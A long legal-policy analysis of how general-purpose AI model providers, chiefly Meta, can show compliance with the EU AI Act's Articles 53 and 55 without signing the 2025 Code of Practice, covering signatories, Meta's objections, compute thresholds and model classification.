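# Demonstrating EU AI Act compliance without signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

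## The duties on model providers and the two ways to show they are met

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, assess and limit severe risks. The European Commission supervises them through its AI Office. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that sets out measures for meeting these duties. Most of the large American and European developers signed it. Meta announced the same month that it would not, as PPC Land's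 *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reported. A company that does not sign the Code still has all of these duties and must show the Commission by other means that it meets them.

### Models, providers and systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products and systems. This definition gives developers nothing to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (the Guidelines) add a rule of thumb based on training compute. This is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate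 language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech does not meet the definition, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does one narrow task. A model below the threshold can still qualify if, exceptionally, it handles a wide range of tasks well.

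A provider is a person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, but it can be free. Downloads and access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) can both count. Providers based outside the EU are also covered, and must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

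Providers have extra duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, due to either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission includes the risk of losing control over a model. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model by decision.

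It is hard to say how many companies this covers. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief written when the Code came out, put about 33 models above the 10²⁵ threshold, whereas the Code's drafters had expected the class to include 5 to 15 providers at any time. The brief treats this as a mismatch between the intended and actual scope, but the first figure counts models and the second counts providers, and one provider can have several models above the threshold.

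The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so a provider that reads a definition differently should expect to have to defend its reading.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must:

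- draw up technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which must include a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works from text and data mining;
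- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) along with information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

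Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
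- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

The Commission reads the Article 55 duties as continuous. In the Guidelines, it treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities, and it counts the provider's later changes as part of the same model. Providers therefore have to assess and mitigate risk both before and after release.

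Under Article 52, a provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Developers plan their compute in advance, so this duty can arise before the main training run starts. It applies whether the provider uses the Code or other means to show compliance.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and leave out much of the detail. For example, a provider must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, but the Act does not specify which attackers the defences should be able to stop. Soder and Prović describe this breadth as deliberate, since detailed rules could be obsolete before anyone applied them. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but that can take years and the duties were due to start in August 2025, so the Code served as a stopgap.

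Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code over eleven months in a process the AI Office organised. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, rights holders and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The final version appeared on 10 July 2025 and has twelve commitments in three chapters.

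The Transparency chapter covers the documentation duties of Article 53. Its main tool is a Model Documentation Form, which a provider fills in for each model. The Copyright chapter has five measures, covering topics including the copyright policy, web crawling and the risk that a model's output infringes copyright. Soder and Prović point out that a provider can follow the chapter to show that it meets the AI Act's copyright duty, but the courts decide whether it complies with copyright law itself.

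The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding and applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework describing how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks, including risk thresholds it sets in advance. The signatory tests each model against those thresholds during development and decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. It sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards at release or shortly after. Other commitments cover security, incident reporting and responsibility for risk within the company. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had similar frameworks before the Code existed.

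A code of practice helps a provider under the Act only if the authorities find it adequate, meaning that it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The AI Board, in which the member states sit, assessed the Code separately and also found it adequate. Both assessments cover only the text of the Code, so they do not establish that any particular signatory complies with the law.

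The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, has since changed the rules on such findings by replacing the paragraph on assessing codes. The AI Office and the Board used to assess codes together. The Commission now does so, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish the result. The old paragraph also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act (a binding measure to carry out a law), giving the code general validity throughout the EU. The new paragraph omits this power, although the 2025 Guidelines still mention it.

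Holistic AI's *Article 56* explains that the Commission can set common rules for all providers only if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither condition is met today, so the Commission cannot use this route to extend the Code to companies that have refused to sign, and the Code remains optional.

### The Code or other adequate means

Article 53(4) governs how a provider shows that it meets its duties. Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets the same rule for models with systemic risk. A provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it meets the duties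 the standard covers. Providers that use neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Until a standard exists, a provider can either rely on the Code or demonstrate compliance by its own means.

The drafting is loose. Taken literally, the last rule applies to any provider that does not follow a code *or* does not comply with a standard, which would include every signatory until a standard appears. In the Guidelines, the Commission instead accepts adherence to an adequate code as enough on its own to demonstrate compliance, and calls this the "straightforward" way to do so. Article 53(4) also still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. The Commission treats a finding of adequacy as enough.

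Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, and the Commission can still find a signatory in breach of the Act. Signing does simplify dealings with the regulator, because the Commission will concentrate on whether the company keeps to the Code. The Commission may also treat the commitments the company has carried out as a mitigating factor when setting a fine.

The Commission expects a non-signatory to report its measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 defines the "adequate" means of compliance that a non-signatory must demonstrate. It may also receive more requests than a signatory for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Soder and Prović expected this extra scrutiny to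 make the Code the practical choice for most providers. They also saw the Code as a guide to how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. If they are right, a company that rejects the Code still has good reason to study it closely.

The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a provider can sign or withdraw at any time. When the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version. A provider can also leave out a chapter, but must then demonstrate compliance with that chapter's duties by other means. The duties are law and apply whatever the provider chooses. A signature counts for little unless the provider carries out the Code's measures, because the Act refers to providers that "adhere" to a code. The AI Office promised that if early signatories had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, it would assume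 good faith and work with them.

### Three dates

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the dates on which the duties take effect. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and any model placed on the market since then must comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

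During the year between the first two dates, the Commission could not fine anyone, but it maintained throughout that the duties applied. The AI Office held informal exchanges with providers about their practices, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission still prefers to start with these dialogues and may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

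The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the enforcement powers, but gave providers of general-purpose models no extra time. This can cause confusion because the change that drew most attention was a delay. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes that delay as applying to high-risk AI systems, which come under a different part of the Act.

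### Who has signed

The European Commission publishes a list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list is undated, but on 9 September 2026 it named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. Six are large American firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are European developers, and Cohere is Canadian. The other eleven are ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must use alternative adequate means to show that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations.

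The list of signatories has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 names at the start of August 2025, and an older copy of the European Commission's page has 28, not counting xAI. Eight of those 28 are no longer listed, and one new name has been added. The Commission gives no reason for the departures, but all eight were small organisations, among them Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing. Every large developer on the older list is still there, and the Commission stated in 2026 that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed.

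Meta is not on the list, though some law firms' websites wrongly include it. The mistake may come from confusion with the similarly named Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which Meta did sign (European Commission, 2026). That code covers marking and labelling the output of AI systems and has no bearing on the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

All Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are also absent from the list, although Chinese companies make the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. If such a company places a general-purpose model on the EU market in the course of its business, it is in the same legal position as Meta and must show by its own means that it meets the duties that apply to that model.

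## Meta's reasons for refusing to sign, and the replies

### Kaplan's statement

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out and the same day the Commission published the Guidelines. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan objected that the Code introduces "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, also quotes Kaplan's prediction that this "over-reach" would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them.

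Kaplan did not name any article, chapter or measure, so outsiders cannot tell which provisions Meta's lawyers found unacceptable, or whether Meta would have signed a narrower Code.

Meta had been critical for some time. Kroet mentions earlier complaints that the Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifles innovation. Torchio and Goodger (2025) write in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre policy brief, that industry, especially foreign companies, opposed strict measures on copyright and risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign. They cite a February 2025 Euronews report in which a senior Meta official warned that penalising American companies would not make Europe competitive. The US administration also lobbied against the Code that spring.

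The drafters made concessions after February. According to Torchio and Goodger, the final text dropped whistleblower protections and a disputed two-tier list of systemic risks, but kept external assessments of models and some public transparency. The Commission also made clear that a company could opt out of whole chapters. Meta refused to sign even after that clarification, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out.

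A year later Meta signed the separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, along with nearly 200 other organisations, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). At the time, Markus Reinisch, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe, asked for "clarity, rather than more confusion" and warned against "adding additional regulatory complexity for providers". PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) notes that a company can accept one code and reject the other without contradiction. Both codes are voluntary ways to show compliance with duties that apply anyway, so Meta evidently has no objection to such codes in principle. But Reinisch's remarks were about labels and don't indicate which parts of the 2025 Code Meta had in mind.

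### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Kaplan named no clause, so checking the second objection requires guessing which measures he meant. Five are good candidates: evaluation by outsiders, the Model Report, published summaries of safety documents, promotion of a "healthy risk culture", and the copyright rules on web crawling and infringing outputs.

A fair way to test whether a measure in the Code adds a duty is to ask whether a provider could leave it out and still do everything that Articles 53 and 55 require. If not, the measure only spells out an existing duty. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, help with this test because courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves.

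According to Torchio and Goodger, the Code requires external evaluation of new models with systemic risk and free access for evaluators to the most capable versions. The Code exempts models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, called the evaluator access provision controversial. Article 55(1)(a) of the Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, but does not specify who should carry out the evaluation. The European Commission's *Recital 114* allows adversarial testing, as appropriate, "through internal or independent external testing".

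The legislators thus considered outside testing and left it optional. The Code adds a duty by making it the normal case. The best counterargument relies on the words "state of the art". *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the drafts from early 2025, observed that many leading AI companies already had voluntary external audits. If nearly all of them did, a provider that tested only in-house might fall behind the state of the art and so breach Article 55 itself. This is possible, but the Article applies the phrase to protocols and tools, which concern how to test a model, not who tests it.

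Under Commitment 7, signatories agree to create a Model Report "before placing a model on the market", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They can refer to information they have already sent to the AI Office, and smaller companies can give less detail. Signatories don't have to send the Office the full report until they release the model, so the Office does not approve it first. Torchio and Goodger consider this dangerously late, because the regulator may learn of a new capability only when the public already has it.

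The Act already requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks and document its adversarial testing, which gives it most of the material for a Model Report. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The Code adds a requirement to send the AI Office a Model Report on every covered model without waiting for a request. Under Article 53 of the Act, the AI Office gets technical documentation when it asks for it, and Article 55 requires unprompted reports only about serious incidents. However, staying outside the Code saves a company little of this work, because the Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures too.

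**Published summaries.** Under Commitment 10, signatories publish summarised versions of their safety framework and Model Reports "as necessary". Article 55 of the Act has no comparable requirement for safety documents. Article 53(1)(d) does require a public summary of the content used for training. Bristows' *EU AI Act general purpose AI code of practice compliance tools published*, a note by a London law firm, stresses that the template for that summary has a different legal status from the Code, since the duty behind it is in the Act. Because the legislators required publication there but not for safety documents, this is the clearest addition of the five.

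A defender of the measure could reply that publication lets outside researchers find risks the provider has missed, so it falls under the duty to mitigate risk. But that reading would make almost any helpful act a legal obligation. The measure would require little extra work from Meta, which already has a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded that framework along with those of eleven other providers.

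**Healthy risk culture**, a phrase from Measure 8.3, sounds furthest from anything a statute would normally require. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains it as getting the people responsible for risk to take "a reasoned and balanced approach". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of a company regularly reminding staff of its whistleblower protection policy and letting them challenge decisions internally.

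Recital 114 offers some support, since it suggests "putting in place risk-management policies, such as accountability". That covers the rest of Commitment 8 well, which is about deciding who is responsible for which risk and giving those people adequate resources. Including culture is a stretch. It is unlikely but possible that a provider could assess and mitigate every risk competently with staff who never discussed risk, so Measure 8.3 adds a light duty. The grades in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggest that companies have not taken risk culture very seriously. Meta's framework scored 10% on it, as did the framework of Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed the Code. Eight of the twelve providers scored 10% or lower, and the best scored 50%. These grades are for written documents, and a company may have a better culture than its framework describes.

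Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must use "state-of-the-art technologies" to find and respect any "reservation of rights", the legal term for a rights holder's refusal to allow text and data mining. The Code applies this requirement directly by making crawlers obey robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists what automated visitors may not collect. A provider that ignored robots.txt would find it hard to comply with rights holders' refusals, because that file is the most common way of expressing them.

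The other crawling rules have a slightly weaker basis. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), signatories may not bypass effective technical protections such as access controls, and must keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing copyright on a commercial scale. EU copyright law already protects such access controls, so a policy to comply with that law would have to respect them. The exclusion of pirate sites is more specific than anything in Article 53, and it was a late change. An earlier draft asked only for reasonable efforts to avoid such sites, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, which summarises an analysis by Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry.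 Still, a company that knowingly collected its training data from pirate sites would struggle to defend its copyright policy with or without the Code.

The measure on infringing outputs is the most debatable part of the copyright chapter. Signatories adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against such outputs and forbid infringing uses in their terms. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy on copyright law as a whole, which also applies to copies a model produces. The measure is therefore better seen as spelling out that duty, although the Article's one example, the reservation of rights, concerns only what goes into a model. Crowell & Moring point out that the measure is milder than many national copyright laws, because it requires only reasonable safeguards, while those laws can hold a company liable for an infringing copy however hard it tried to prevent one.

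Kaplan was right that the Code goes beyond the Act, but he exaggerated in saying "far beyond". The additions concern who tests a model, what the regulator receives without asking, what the public sees and how a company treats its staff. None of them requires providers to control a new kind of risk, and the copyright measures stay close to the Act's text.

According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a code may go further than the law, because the Act requires it to cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 "at a minimum". During the drafting, the article reports, industry wanted nothing beyond the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted extras such as mandatory external assessments. The article suggested that the Commission could satisfy both sides by keeping voluntary extras out of enforcement. It could explicitly promise that such extras would never trigger action beyond the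 legal minimum, or create a safe harbour that protects companies from penalties if they make an honest effort.

The European Commission plans to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, without distinguishing measures that restate the law from measures that exceed it. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a note by lawyers, describes the Code as voluntary and not intended to impose new duties. The strongest form of Meta's complaint is that, although signing is voluntary, the regulator will also check companies that sign against the measures that exceed the law.

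A non-signatory can use this distinction in its gap analysis. If it lacks a published summary, it can answer that Article 55 does not require one, but it cannot give the same answer about robots.txt.

### Legal uncertainty inside and outside the Code

Kaplan also objected that signing creates uncertainty. The Commission asks for the signature of someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. But according to the Code's own objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A provider could carry out every measure in the Code and still lose a case, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Crowell & Moring concluded that the Code is useful as best practice but does not provide legal certainty.

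Some of the Code's wording is also vague. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the Commission published the report mentioned above on how Commitment 8 "should be interpreted". The report applies the usual methods of legal interpretation (wording, surrounding law and purpose) and turns the results into priorities and a checklist. It concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, which it describes as the part most in need of clarification. If one of the ten commitments in the Safety and Security chapter needs this much explanation, Kaplan's criticism of the July 2025 text had some merit. The explanation is now available to everyone, including companies that did not sign.

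A company might also worry about committing itself to a text that will change, but a revision cannot bind signatories without their consent, because they will be invited to sign the new version. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which puts the first review in 2027 at the latest. Some proposals for that review are demanding, such as Torchio and Goodger's call for interim Model Reports before deployment, the return of the whistleblower protections, and copyright rules for data obtained by means other than crawling. Two smaller doubts are that the AI Office can issue guidance on the Code's concepts between revisions without new signatures, and that the FAQ does not explain how much a signature on the old text is worth once a new one exists.

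Signatories can withdraw at any time, which limits the damage in either case. A company that leaves the Code is then in the same position as Meta. The main difference is that the AI Office will already have the reports the company sent as a signatory.

Several lawyers have argued that the uncertainty is worse outside the Code. Scannell and Moore saw a two-tier system, in which the AI Office would assume that signatories that fell short were acting in good faith and would help them, while non-signatories faced immediate legal risk. They therefore questioned how voluntary the Code was. Bristows understood the Commission to be saying that not signing "may be more trouble than it's worth".

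The argument is sound, although Scannell and Moore overstated how immediate the risk was, since the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. The promise of good faith was also meant for companies that needed time to implement a newly published Code, and it will matter less over time. The lasting difference is that a signatory can point to a list of measures the Commission has already found adequate, while a non-signatory has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate, without a definition of the term.

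Much of the uncertainty comes from the Act and affects both signatories and non-signatories. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty by making systemic risk a flexible legal category, rather than resolving it. If this is correct, Meta would face the same difficulty with or without the Code. Uncertainty is a fair criticism of the Code but a weak reason for refusing to sign, because demonstrating compliance another way is even less certain.

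### The call for delay and the Commission's reply

Kaplan's post also cited a letter in which over 40 of Europe's largest companies asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", as LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* reported. The post said that Meta shared their concerns.

The letter, published on 3 July 2025, asked for a two-year pause before key duties for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models took effect. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, lists ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral among the companies. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* adds Airbus and Lufthansa, and counts 46 heads of companies, forums and associations. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations that could threaten Europe's competitiveness in AI, according to Agence Europe's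 *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

The companies' letter gives Meta only limited support. They published it a week before the final Code appeared, so they cannot have been objecting to the Code's final wording. They objected to the Act, and wanted more time and simpler rules. Mistral signed the letter and later the Code, so a company can evidently believe that the law came too early and still find the Code the easiest way to comply.

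The Commission did not agree to a general grace period. Thomas Regnier, its spokesperson on digital matters, said that the AI Board was discussing when companies should implement the Code and was considering the end of 2025. He added that this would be well before enforcement, which was due to start in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The companies later got part of what they wanted when the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the duties for general-purpose models started on time.

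The Commission mainly responded to companies that would not sign by warning them about extra requests for information and model access, which its FAQ presents as a practical matter and not a punishment. The closest thing to a reply on the substance is the favourable opinion of 1 August 2025, which CADE reported. That opinion does not answer Kaplan's objection that the code goes beyond the Act, because a code that covered the Act's duties and added others would also receive a favourable opinion.

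### Google's reservations

Google shared some of Meta's worries but signed anyway. It said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first version, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. It was concerned about rules that depart from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals", and having to reveal trade secrets.

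Google's objections are more specific than anything in Kaplan's post, though Google did not cite particular measures either. The first presumably refers to the copyright chapter, most likely to the pirate-site exclusion and the rule on outputs. The chapter also contains a provision that websites should not suffer in search results for opting out of AI training. This provision affects Google more than most companies and has little basis in Article 53.

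The worry about approvals has a less clear basis, since the Code does not make a release depend on the AI Office's consent. Preparing a Model Report and arranging outside evaluation could still delay a launch. On trade secrets, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) preserves commercial confidentiality to the extent that EU law requires, and places information sent to the AI Office under Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. That rule helps less with published summaries, because the company has to decide what to leave out of them.

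Google signed the Code but still criticised the rules, and said it would work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate. A year later it signed the labelling code with a similar warning about complexity. Meta could also have signed in 2025 and still criticised the rules.

### Signing, signing in part and not signing

Signing makes most sense for a company that already does most of what the Code asks. The company gets simpler dealings with the Commission and perhaps a lower fine if it breaks the rules. In return, it has to add some practices, which are mostly modest, with outside evaluation the most expensive. Signatories can still face regulatory scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in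 response.

A company that objects only to particular chapters can sign the others, as xAI has done. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed splitting the Code into separate codes on intellectual property, transparency and risk, partly so that a dispute over one would not delay the others. The right to opt out of chapters achieves much of this. The Transparency chapter was the obvious one for Meta to sign, because it contains none of the five contested measures and its main tool is a form for information that the Act largely requires anyway. Kaplan did not explain why Meta rejected this option too. The omission suggests, though this is a guess, that Meta objected to more than a handful of clauses, perhaps to the whole approach.

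The case for not signing rests on the measures the Code adds to the Act, such as outside evaluators and published summaries. A company that believes the Act does not require these measures can comply with the Act alone and defend that reading before the Commission and, if necessary, the Court of Justice. If it signed and then left them out, it would be failing to adhere to a code it had accepted. A company that does not sign also remains free to design its own safeguards, which may suit a developer whose models or release methods differ from those the drafters had in mind.

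A provider that does not sign has to write its own justification for every duty, answer more questions and do without the possible reduction in fines. Refusing to sign will rarely be worthwhile for a small provider. A company of Meta's size has the resources to do it, but it will have to set out its objections measure by measure, which Kaplan's post did not do.

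## Sorting a provider's models by duty and by date

A company that does not sign the Code has to work out what it must prove, and for which models. That depends on whether each model is on the EU market, when it entered that market and whether it carries systemic risk. A provider that wrongly classifies a model as one without systemic risk will skip the work Article 55 requires.

### Entering the EU market

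A model enters the EU market when its provider first makes it available there. The European Commission counts downloads, APIs, and chatbots or mobile apps built on the model. Internal use can also count if the model runs processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A social media company that used an unreleased model to moderate European users' posts might therefore already have placed it on the market.

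A new version number does not necessarily mean a new model, because everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run counts as the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, notes that under the draft a provider's own fine-tuning could have created a new model, a possibility the final text rules out.

A model that was on the EU market before August 2025 keeps its August 2027 deadline even if the provider releases improved versions in the meantime, but a model from a new pre-training run does not get this extra time. The Commission does not require providers to retrain the older models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

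### Estimating the compute

The provider should estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must keep monitoring the total, since later training can raise it above that threshold. The Commission describes two estimation methods but accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the average share of that speed they achieve (U):

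C = N × L × H × U

The architecture method suits large language models of the standard dense type. It needs only the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), the small pieces of text from which a model learns:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The compute total for systemic risk includes pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the provider later discarded. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate.

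The two methods give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two for Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025. The model uses only 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for any one token, so P is 17 billion. Meta's model card lists about 40 trillion training tokens, which makes 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The card also reports 5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, the hardware method gives 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are below the threshold, but a true value 30% above the hardware estimate would exceed it. Meta knows its actual utilisation, so it could easily settle whether the model crosses the threshold.

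### Notification, objections and the representative

A provider whose estimate passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining its method. If it doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

The notification duty is less clear for a company that has not yet decided whether to release a model in Europe. The Act defines a provider as one that places a model on the EU market, yet the notification can fall due during training. Orrick notes that the Guidelines barely explain how the duties apply during development. A company seriously considering a European release would be unwise to wait until launch day.

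A provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The main evidence is benchmark results, or forecasts of them. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it regards safeguards as a way of meeting the Article 55 duties.

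The standard also rises as the best models improve, so a model well over 10²⁵ FLOP may still be unexceptional. But the duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's objection. They end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the objection. If it rejects the objection, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. The provider can comment on a draft rejection before it becomes final. If the Commission has designated a model because of the model's capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

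Providers from outside the EU must also give their authorised representative a written mandate. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and deals with the AI Office. This is a small task for Meta because it has a large subsidiary in Dublin.

### What open weights change

The open-source exemption removes the need for a representative and the two documentation duties in Article 53. The legislators reasoned that publishing a model's weights under an open licence already makes the model transparent. Such a release reveals little about the training data, however, so the exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary. It ends once a model carries systemic risk, because openness does not make a dangerous capability safer. The European Commission also rules out licences that forbid commercial use, require payment for it, or demand a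 separate licence from companies with more than a certain number of users.

### Meta's models

In 2026 Meta replaced its Llama models with a new family called Muse. The first, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April with closed weights. *Life After Llama* lists its parameter count and training data as undisclosed, and systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* says the launch materials gave no total for training compute. Meta said its rebuilt methods could match the older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). Muse Spark is considerably more capable than Maverick, though, so it may have used as much compute as Maverick or more.

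The best clue comes from Muse Spark Open, a version with downloadable weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Some models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Meta used as many, pre-training alone took about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fine-tuning and synthetic data could easily have taken the total over the threshold.

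Muse Wonder, the most capable model in the family, is an easier case. Meta trained it in Prometheus, a data centre of around one gigawatt, according to News.at's *Muse Wonder* (2026). By the Commission's hardware method, 100,000 H100 chips at 50% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under two and a half days, and a gigawatt can power several times that many chips.

In the table, "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from published facts that neither Meta nor the Commission has confirmed.

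| Model and release date | Weights | Training compute | EU availability | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (5 April 2025) | Open, with commercial limits | Scout: 4.1–8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (inferred) | Partial: the licence excludes EU developers but not end users | Article 53 by 2 August 2027, if it was on the EU market before August 2025; probably not Article 55 (inferred) |
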